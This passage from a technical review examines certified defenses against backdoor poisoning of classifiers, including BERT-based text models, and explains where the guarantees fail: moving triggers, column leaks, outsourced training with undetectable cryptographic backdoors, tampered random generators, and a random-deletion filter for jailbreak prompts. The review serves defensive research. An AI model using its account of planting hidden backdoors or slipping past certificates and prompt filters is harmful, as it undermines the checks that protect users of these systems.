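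A trigger of t different words can affect at most t votes. The certified radius is half the leading label's margin, rounded down, as in feature partition aggregation. With seven groups and a unanimous vote, the prediction withstands three trigger words. All the classifiers start from the same pretrained BERT model, which the proof treats as clean.

The next table gives certified accuracy against one trigger word when the attacker also changes the labels of the poisoned texts. HSOL is a collection of short texts labeled toxic or normal.

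| Texts poisoned | Defense | SST-2 | HSOL | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | TextGuard | 39.0% | 62.3% | 75.9% |
| 1% | Deep partition aggregation | 0% | 12.4% | 0% |
| 1% | Bagging | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |
| 10% | TextGuard | 36.2% | 60.1% | 75.0% |
| 10% | Deep partition aggregation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | Bagging | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The guarantees of the other two defenses depend on the number of poisoned texts. If 1% of the HSOL training set is poisoned, that is about 58 texts, so deep partition aggregation needs at least 116 classifiers to certify anything. TextGuard needs only three classifiers for a single trigger word, however many texts contain it.

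Longer triggers require more groups, which leaves fewer words in each. An SST-2 text has 19 words on average, so with seven groups each classifier typically reads fewer than three words. On HSOL with seven groups and no false labels, accuracy is 82.9% without a trigger. Certified accuracy is 64.2% against one trigger word, 40.0% against two and 15.3% against three.

These HSOL figures depend on the trigger being the same in every text, so that it always corrupts the same groups. Pei and colleagues try every set of corrupted groups, calculate the accuracy over the whole test set for each, and report the lowest. Certifying each text separately, which allows a different worst set for each text, gives only 33.3% against two trigger words. The higher figure guarantees accuracy over the test set as a whole but doesn't identify which predictions are safe.

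### Triggers and labels that TextGuard leaves out

The certificate assumes that the attacker inserts words from a fixed set and perhaps reorders the text. It doesn't cover triggers that delete or replace other words. For example, an attacker might paraphrase each training text into a particular sentence structure, which would change different words in different texts. Together, these changes could affect every group.

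The guarantee also doesn't cover false labels. If the attacker changes labels, the certificate compares the prediction with that of a model trained on data without the trigger words but with the false labels. In the HSOL tests with seven groups, accuracy without trigger words was 76.1% when the attacker relabeled 10% of the training texts and 39.0% when the attacker relabeled 30%. The certificate doesn't count this loss as an effect of the attack, so it is a full joint certificate only if the attacker doesn't change any labels.

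Pei and colleagues also built a version without a proof, in which each classifier reads the whole test text in its original order. This version divides up only the words that look like possible triggers. When trained on clean data, it labeled 92.4% of HSOL texts correctly, compared with 95.4% for an undefended model. With 10% of the training texts poisoned, a single-word trigger succeeded on 12.1% of test texts. A paraphrasing attack succeeded on 44.2%, compared with 98.2% without a defense. Its success rate rose to 60.6% when 30% of the training texts were poisoned.

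### Hiding the connections in a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the connections between them, such as a social media user's followers and who follows whom. In *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) study neural networks that label whole graphs, for example as belonging to a fake or a genuine user. In their defense, a feature is a pair of nodes, and its value is whether the two are connected. For each vote, the defense keeps a random 10% of the pairs and removes any connections in the other pairs.

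The proof still works even though a hidden pair looks the same as an unconnected one, just as it would if hidden pixels were painted black. After hiding pairs, the defense has to recalculate any inputs that are calculated from the graph, such as each node's number of connections. Otherwise, those inputs would reveal connections that the vote is not supposed to use.

The guarantee covers only small triggers. The attacker picks t nodes and replaces all the connections among them with a chosen pattern, which can change up to t(t − 1)/2 pairs. Graphs in the Twitter dataset have 63 nodes on average, and a graph of that size has 1,953 pairs. With 10% of the pairs visible, a unanimous vote withstands six changed pairs, or a four-node trigger. The tests used 100 votes per graph, and the allowance for sampling error lowers the limit to three nodes.

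The attacks were much larger. A trigger with 20% of the average number of nodes has 13 nodes and can change up to 78 node pairs, so more than 99.9% of the votes could include part of it. Certifying against it would require basing each vote on at most 16 of the 1,953 pairs.

The defense nevertheless reduced the attack's success rate on Twitter by 39 percentage points at this size, while accuracy on clean graphs fell by only two points. The certificate can't explain this result, but many votes were probably based on too little of the trigger to activate the backdoor. When the trigger was 30% of the average graph size, the defense reduced the success rate by less than one point. All the certified trigger sizes on Twitter were below 10% of the average graph size, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that large triggers require new defenses.

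When the training data were clean, training on partly hidden graphs raised the ensemble's accuracy on clean Twitter graphs from 48% to 71%. When the training data were poisoned, it reduced the trigger's success rate from 97% to 35%.

The guarantee covers only test-time attacks, and a joint certificate would be harder to obtain by dividing up the features. The vibration sensor is the same column in every row of the factory's table, but a pair of nodes in one graph has no counterpart in the next. An attacker can place the trigger on different nodes in each graph, so there is no fixed set of pairs to withhold from a classifier.

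### Scoring each word's influence on the vote

An attack that exceeds the certified radius may change the prediction, and the defender would then want to know which words caused the change. Standard explanation methods, such as Shapley values, measure how the output changes as features are added or removed. They often need more than 1,000 altered versions of the input. An ensemble may need 1,000 votes for each version, so explaining one prediction could take a million runs of the base classifier.

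EnsembleSHAP, the method that Wang and Jia propose, reuses the votes the ensemble has already cast. Every vote for the winning label is worth one point, which the method divides equally among the k features that the vote was based on. A feature's score is its total number of points divided by the number of votes:

score of feature i = (1/k) × (share of all votes that use feature i and go to the winning label)

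Suppose k = 2 and 32 of the pump's 45 votes are for "faulty". If all nine votes that use the vibration sensor are for "faulty", its score is 9 × ½ / 45 = 0.10. If only five of the nine votes that use the pressure sensor are for "faulty", its score is about 0.06. The ten scores always add up to the winning label's share of the votes, here 32/45 or about 0.71, because each winning vote contributes k portions of 1/k and each losing vote contributes nothing.

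In a random sample of votes, some features appear more often and would score higher by chance. The method corrects for this by taking the share of winning votes among the votes that use each feature and dividing it by d. The corrected scores only approximately add up to the vote share, but they identify the important words better.

Wang and Jia prove that the exact scores rank features in the same order as Shapley values calculated for the ensemble's vote share. The proof assumes that the ensemble guesses at random when fewer than k features are available. The sizes of the scores are less meaningful than their order, because a feature with no influence still gets points from the winning votes that include it.

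### A guarantee for attacks beyond the radius

An attacker might try to change a text's label while keeping the altered words low in the ranking. The certified detection theorem limits how well this can work. If the attacker changes the label by altering at most r words, and the defender lists the words with the highest scores for the new label, the theorem gives a minimum number of altered words that must be on the list.

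An attacker can overturn a lead only by winning votes for the new label in feature subsets that contain a changed word. Those votes raise the changed words' scores. An unchanged word gains only from the votes it shares with a changed word, which are a small fraction of the total when k and r are small compared with d, so the changed words tend to rank highest. The guarantee is strongest when the original lead was wide, because the attacker then has to win more votes.

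One step of the proof fails when there are more than two labels. Wang and Jia assume that the new label must gain at least half of the original lead, but the leader can also fall behind by losing votes to the remaining labels. Suppose 13 sensors cast one vote each, split 5, 4, 2 and 2. An attacker who controls two of the leader's sensors can give one vote to each of the two weakest labels. The runner-up then wins with 4 votes to 3, 3 and 3, although neither of the attacker's sensors voted for it and both have a score of zero for it. This can happen on AG News, which has four labels, but not on the two-label datasets SST-2 and IMDb (a collection of longer film reviews).

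The theorem also can't be used to tell whether an attack took place. Calculating the minimum requires the votes on the clean text, and a defender who receives only the altered text doesn't have them. The theorem is therefore more useful for evaluating the method on test data than for certifying the explanation of a suspicious input.

In the text experiments, the share of changed words certified to appear on the list rose as the list grew and fell as the attacker changed more words. Wang and Jia also tested images, treating each square patch as a feature and listing the top 5% of patches. On ImageNette, the calculated detection rate averaged 96% for one altered patch and 84% for five. ImageNette has ten classes, so the problem with more than two labels applies to the five-patch figure.

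### How well the scores find the important words

To test the scores without relying on the theorem, Wang and Jia deleted the 10% of words with the highest scores and counted how often the ensemble's label changed. More frequent changes mean the method found words the prediction depended on. Each test used 200 texts, with 80% of the words hidden in each vote.

| Texts | Method | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
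|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | EnsembleSHAP | 36.5% | 60.0% | 17.5% |
| No attack | Shapley values | 32.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Backdoor trigger | EnsembleSHAP | 40.0% | 81.0% | 73.5% |
| Backdoor trigger | Shapley values | 38.0% | 52.0% | 72.5% |
| Word substitution | EnsembleSHAP | 68.0% | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| Word substitution | Shapley values | 60.0% | 84.5% | 85.0% |

EnsembleSHAP does better in every case, most clearly on IMDb. The comparison favors it somewhat, because the Shapley values were calculated for the base classifier rather than the ensemble being tested. Calculating them for the ensemble would have been too slow. EnsembleSHAP takes about 0.03 seconds per text once the votes have been collected.

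For the backdoor tests, the researchers poisoned 10% of the training texts and inserted the trigger word three times into each test text. Among texts where the trigger fooled the ensemble, the five highest-scoring words included an average of 97.5% of the inserted triggers on SST-2, 89.2% on IMDb and 92.9% on AG News. With Shapley values, the figure for IMDb was 49.1%.

These backdoor results are empirical. They don't establish a joint certificate, because the ensemble's single base classifier was trained on the poisoned texts. The detection theorem doesn't strictly cover the test texts either, because it assumes that the attacker changes existing words, and these triggers were inserted.

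### Random deletion as a filter for prompts

Random deletion can also filter harmful prompts to language models. As Wang and Jia describe it, the filter removes random parts of a prompt, has the model respond to each shortened copy, and labels each response "harmful" or "non-harmful" by checking for keywords. It then combines the labels to decide whether to accept the prompt. The method assumes that prompts designed to get around a model's safety training tend to fail when parts are missing. The counting argument limits the share of labels that changing a few words of a given prompt can affect, provided the model always gives the same response to the same copy. It doesn't prove that the labels are correct, and it offers no guarantee against someone who writes the entire prompt.

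## Which assumptions can fail, and which attacks fall outside the guarantee?

Someone who writes an entire prompt controls all of its features, so the attack exceeds any certified radius. The counting proof is still correct but doesn't cover it. Other failures invalidate the proof because a vote that the defender counted as untouched has changed. In a third kind of case, the proof is correct and the attack is within the certified radius, but the certified label is wrong. The table sorts the main assumptions by what happens when they fail.

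| Assumption | Example of a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker changes few features | A faint pattern covers the whole image | Attack is outside the guarantee |
| The trigger stays in the same features | A small patch moves from one training image to the next | Attack is outside the joint certificate |
| Each source feeds few features | One sender sets 25 columns of a traffic table | Attack is outside the guarantee |
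| Each vote depends only on its own features | Software fills in a missing reading from other columns | Proof fails |
| The defender trains honestly | A hired company plants a backdoor | Joint certificate fails |
| Random draws are really random | An attacker tampers with the generator | Sampled certificates fail |
| A stable label is a correct label | A real fault shows up in only two readings | Proof holds, label is wrong |

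False labels, discussed earlier, are also outside the basic joint certificate.

### Faint changes to every pixel

A sparse certificate depends only on how many pixels change, so for MNIST with k = 45, no guarantee covers an attack that changes 12 pixels, even if each changes by only one shade of gray.

Certificates based on measures other than the L0 count also cover dense changes, but with a smaller bound on each pixel. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives a general conversion formula. Under it, a certificate against changes of Euclidean length up to 1 in a 784-pixel image also covers a change of up to 1/28 in every pixel at once. No such conversion exists for the L0 count, because changing every pixel, however slightly, gives r = 784.

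Several standard backdoor triggers are dense in this way. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) tests two of them, Blend and WaNet. Blend mixes a faint picture into each image, which in this paper is Hello Kitty at 20% strength. WaNet warps the image slightly. Rotating an image also changes most pixel values, and Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates based on the size of a change are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts. The ensemble can't guarantee its prediction against these changes even when the vote is unanimous, because every vote uses altered pixels.

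An attacker may obtain a certificate for the wrong label. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, lighten and darken an image in smooth patterns that look natural. They choose the pattern so that the classifier gives the image and its noisy copies the same wrong label. Against Cohen and colleagues' Gaussian noise defense, the version that changes all color channels by the same amount succeeded on 98.5% of the CIFAR-10 images on which the defense did not abstain.

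On CIFAR-10, the mislabeled images had larger certified radii on average than the originals at all four noise levels, for example 0.65 compared with 0.47. On ImageNet, they had larger radii only at the lowest noise level, and only slightly. At the highest level, the average radius was 0.64 for mislabeled images and 1.04 for the originals. All these certificates were technically true, because each covered only small changes to the image the classifier received, so a large radius is not evidence that an input is genuine. Ghiasi and colleagues did not attack masked-input ensembles, but a dense change could also change those ensembles' votes, and a unanimous vote for a wrong label gets the maximum radius.

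The noise-based defenses described earlier cover a warp only if it hardly changes the pixel values.

### A trigger that moves

A joint certificate counts every feature that the attacker changes anywhere in the training data. If the trigger is a 3 × 3 white patch that is always in the same corner, then r = 9, which is below the best median radii of separately trained ensembles on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (12 and 13 pixels). But if the attacker puts the patch in a different place in each image, r includes every pixel that the patch covers in any image. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so 121 placements are enough to cover every pixel. An attacker could exceed any jointly certified radius with 121 poisoned images, or 0.24% of the training set, while changing only nine pixels in each.

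A backdoor attack can still work when the trigger moves from image to image. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) found that backdoors trained with a fixed trigger are less reliable when the trigger in the test image differs from the one used in training. But *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) avoided this weakness by varying the trigger during training. Its simplest attack draws a new random pattern for each image and puts it in a random place. The attack worked almost every time, and the backdoored network still labeled 92% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92.4% for a clean network. The attacker can do this by poisoning the training data, without controlling the training process.

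Other ways of counting can handle a trigger that changes position. A test-time certificate for nine pixels covers the patch wherever it appears in the test image, but it takes the poisoned model as given. PECAN divides the training examples among classifiers, so 121 poisoned images count as 121 examples wherever the patch is. TextGuard solves the problem for words by dividing up the vocabulary, but there is no obvious equivalent for pixels. The problem is smaller in the factory because each sensor's readings always go in the same column, so an attacker would have to control many sensors to move the trigger.

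### One source that feeds many columns

The certified radius is measured in columns, but an attacker usually controls a source, such as a device or a network connection. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) sorts the columns of three network-traffic datasets by whether a remote sender can set them directly. The sender can directly set 14 columns in one dataset, 25 in another and 27 in the third.

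Many of these columns summarize the same packets. One dataset, for example, has the minimum, maximum, total, average and standard deviation of the payload sizes. A single unusually large packet changes four of these columns, all but the minimum. The largest median radius that Hammoudeh and Lowd's ensembles reached on tabular data is also four columns.

The defender can put these columns in one feature set, as with the four sensors that share a cable, but has to know which columns the source affects. Li also lists columns that a sender can influence indirectly, such as the average delay between packets in both directions, and leaves them out of the certificate. In a physical system, a saboteur who loosens a bolt on the pump may also change the vibration, pressure and current readings together, even though every sensor reports accurately.

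Another option is to certify only against small changes. Li does this by adding noise to all the directly controlled columns, and the guarantee covers changes to all of them at once. If each column can shift by up to 0.05 on its rescaled range, certified accuracy is between 55% and 100% on two of the three datasets. The method worked on the third only after training with more noise.

### Leaks between columns

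The proof fails when information leaks from one column into another. Data cleaning can cause this, as can any other processing step that combines columns, because a false value in one column can then affect others.

Suppose the factory divides each row by its total to get proportions. If all ten readings are 1, each becomes 0.10. An attacker who reports a vibration of 91 raises the total to 100, and the other nine readings fall to 0.01. All 45 votes of an ensemble with k = 2 now use altered numbers, although the attacker changed only one sensor. Dividing each column by its own average in the training table is safe, because false values in one column affect only that column.

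Filling in missing values can also spread a false reading from one sensor to another. If the temperature reading is missing, the software might estimate it from the other sensors, so a false vibration reading would produce a false temperature. The factory can avoid this by using a fixed marker for missing values, or by having each separately trained classifier estimate them from only the other columns in its own set.

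Choosing features based on the data can do even more damage. Suppose the factory ranks the larger machine's 100 sensors by how well they predict the labels, keeps the best 50, and gives them to 25 classifiers in order, two at a time. An attacker falsifies the 80th sensor's readings to match the labels, which moves it to first place. The other 49 sensors in the top 50 each move down one place, so all 25 classifiers get a different pair and every vote could change. The factory should assign the sensors before looking at the data, for example at random or by serial number.

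Learned representations cause a similar problem. If a neural network compresses the ten readings into ten new numbers, each new number may depend on every sensor, so dividing those numbers among classifiers doesn't separate the sensors. Likewise, a language model's internal representation of one word depends on the words around it, so a defense has to hide words before the model reads the text.

Li guards against this kind of leak by setting each column's permitted range from the network protocol's rules instead of from the observed data. A defender can also test a whole system by replacing one column with arbitrary values and retraining. Every classifier that doesn't use that column should come out identical. This test can reveal a leak, but passing it doesn't prove there are none.

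### A shared pretrained model

Separately trained classifiers sometimes start from the same pretrained network, as TextGuard's do. If an attacker has tampered with that network, the damage may reach every vote. The joint certificate still holds, but it only compares training on clean and poisoned data from the same starting network, so it doesn't cover a backdoor already in that network. If the factory instead pretrains the shared network on its own table, false values in one column can reach every classifier, and the proof fails.

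Inspecting a downloaded network may not reveal a backdoor. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, plant a backdoor in the final layers of a pretrained image classifier by adding a weak signal along a hidden direction and covering it with random noise. They prove that telling this network from one with only the noise is at least as hard as a form of sparse PCA. That problem is to detect whether random data vary slightly more in one hidden direction that involves few coordinates. Researchers believe that no efficient program can do this at the signal strengths used.

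On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of images, depending on the type of network. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points across all tests. Three existing detection methods did little better than guessing. Further training on other data only sometimes weakened the backdoor.

Choudhary and colleagues attacked single networks, so their results don't show whether the backdoor would survive in many classifiers that each train on a few features. Training from scratch removes this risk. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained their CIFAR-10 ensembles from scratch, using networks small enough to train in about a minute.

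### When someone else does the training

A defender who pays another company to train the classifiers must also trust that company to train them honestly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants a service that makes tiny changes to their applications so that the bank approves them.

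One of their constructions works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component that overrides the classifier's answer whenever one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. Without the key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ, so testing won't reveal the backdoor. Someone who reads the code might still notice the signature check.

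Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can inspect every weight and all the training data. It applies to a simple network whose first layer has fixed random weights. The company uses the right data and training algorithm, but draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution with a secret direction built in. Adding a small pattern along that direction to any input reverses the output of every unit in the first layer, and so reverses the decision. Distinguishing this network from one without the backdoor would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The pattern can be sparse, so a trigger may need to change only a small fraction of the features.

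Suppose the factory hires such a company to train its 25 classifiers, each of which uses four of the machine's 100 sensors. The company can plant a backdoor in all of them. The joint certificate then fails, because its proof assumes that a classifier with no false columns is the one honest training would have produced. But a test-time certificate still holds if the factory itself controls which four readings each classifier receives. Each classifier can respond only to a trigger in its own four sensors, so an attacker who controls five sensors can change at most five votes.

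Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as a major obstacle to certifying robustness. An efficient program that could always decide correctly whether a given network is robust could also distinguish an honestly trained robust network from a backdoored one, which their proof rules out. A voting certificate avoids this obstacle because it proves that a particular vote is stable without deciding whether the base classifier is robust. When the vote is close, the method issues no certificate.

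A similar proposed repair averages the network's outputs over random changes to the input. This limits the effect of small triggers and doesn't require finding the backdoor. It works only for triggers up to a chosen size, so a company that knows the limit can build a backdoor with a larger trigger.

The company could instead prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed algorithm. The proof must also cover the random numbers, so either the client must supply them or several servers must generate them together. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The client also can't rely on further in-house training to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that it behaves identically but gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

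### Random numbers

Sharing a random number generator can also break the separation between classifiers. Suppose the factory trains its 25 classifiers one after another with a single generator. If false vibration readings make the first classifier train for longer and use more random numbers, the other 24 start from different random numbers than they would have with clean data. One false column may therefore change all 25 classifiers. Fixing a separate seed for each classifier, as described earlier, prevents this.

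Masked-input ensembles also need reliable random numbers for each prediction. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) altered one bit in every 64 produced by the default random number generator of NumPy, a widely used Python library. Estimates of a Gaussian noise defense's robustness became too high or too low by a factor of up to 81, but the generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

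The sampling proof for feature masks also requires truly random draws, though Dahiya and colleagues did not test masks. Suppose only 25 of the pump's 45 sensor pairs vote "faulty", and a tampered generator mostly draws those 25. The sample would then suggest a near-unanimous vote and a radius that the full vote doesn't support. Counting every vote avoids this problem.

### Stable but wrong

A certified label can be wrong even if every assumption about the attacker and the training holds. Suppose the ensemble labels a row from the pump "normal" with a certified radius of 2, so it must give the same label to every row that differs from this one in at most two readings. If a worn bearing would change only the vibration and temperature readings, the ensemble provably misses the fault. With a larger radius, it would also miss faults that change more readings.

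Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show the same problem with handwritten digits. They turned a "3" into a "5" by changing 20 pixels. In a test of 100 digits, changing a limited number of pixels led people to agree on a different label for 55. A masked-input ensemble with k = 45 can't certify 20 pixels, but an ensemble of 60 separate classifiers certifies a radius of at least 29 pixels if all 60 agree, which is enough to cover a change that turns one digit into another.

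Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a network certified against changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel, with a certified accuracy of 87% on the test images. On images altered within that limit, the network agreed with human labels 60% of the time when a program had made the changes and 12% of the time when people had. They prove that finding a measure of distance that always respects the true labels is as hard as the classification task itself. The number of changed features is therefore at best a rough guide to whether the right answer has changed.

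Certified accuracy on a test set is also a poor guide to performance on other data. Suppose 80% of last year's rows were correctly classified and certified at r = 1. If the factory then installs a different kind of bearing, each new certificate still proves that a prediction is stable, but the share of correct predictions could be much lower. Cullen and colleagues similarly consider MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet too narrow to predict how a defense will perform elsewhere. Even if the new rows resemble the old ones, an attacker who can wait for a row with a close vote can avoid the roughly 80% that are correctly classified and certified.

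Publishing the certified radii might make attacks easier. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that attackers can use certificates to improve their attacks, since a certificate shows how large an area around an input they can skip when searching. It is safer to show the radii only to people who already have trusted access to the model.

### What is stability against small triggers worth?

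Many practical defenses against backdoors try to find the trigger and train the network to ignore it. Abad and colleagues (2026) show that other triggers may still work afterwards. They measure how the original trigger shifts the network's internal features, then search for a faint change to each image that causes a similar shift.

On CIFAR-10, a repair method called BAN reduced the success rate of the original triggers to between 9% and 21%, but the new triggers succeeded on 74% to 87% of images. After another method, NAD, the original triggers succeeded on 8% to 10% and the new ones on 63% to 85%.

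These figures don't show how much of the success is due to the backdoor. Faint changes designed for a particular image can often fool networks without a backdoor, and Abad and colleagues tested their clean networks only with the original triggers. An ordinary attack that ignored the internal features did about as well on many of the backdoored networks.

A test-time certificate doesn't depend on knowing the trigger, so it covers any substitute trigger that changes at most r features. But the substitutes in these experiments make faint changes spread over the image, so a certificate for sparse changes doesn't cover them. Stability against small triggers is valuable to a defender worried about stickers or hijacked sensors, but much less so if the attacker can edit the whole image.

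Separate training also means that at most nine classifiers in a disjoint ensemble can learn a trigger that is always in the same nine pixels. The others learn no link between the trigger and the target label that a substitute could exploit, though they may still have ordinary weaknesses. This holds only if the labels are clean, but in these experiments the attacker relabeled the poisoned images.

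### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A certificate may understate the protection an ensemble gives in practice. Hammoudeh and Lowd say their plain-vote bound is tight only against a worst-case attacker who can change every vote the attack reaches to any label. Real attacks may change far fewer votes. The attack on Levine and Feizi's MNIST ensemble needed about four times as many pixels as the certificate covered. For network traffic, Li adds that a sender can't choose the average and standard deviation of packet delays independently, so many of the attacks the certificate allows for are impossible.

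*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates in general. It argues that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement for using a model where security is critical, and that certification ends the cycle in which new attacks break each new defense. These are good reasons to want a certificate, but they don't show that an ensemble is safe beyond the certified radius.

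Evidence for that extra protection depends on which attacks researchers have tried. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses. More than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. Most tests used simple, visible patches, and very few included an attacker who adapted to the defense. The reviewers also ran more than 3,000 experiments, and the results varied substantially with the dataset, network and attack.

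Uncertified protection can also disappear quickly. The graph defense described earlier lost it when the trigger grew from 20% to 30% of the average graph size.
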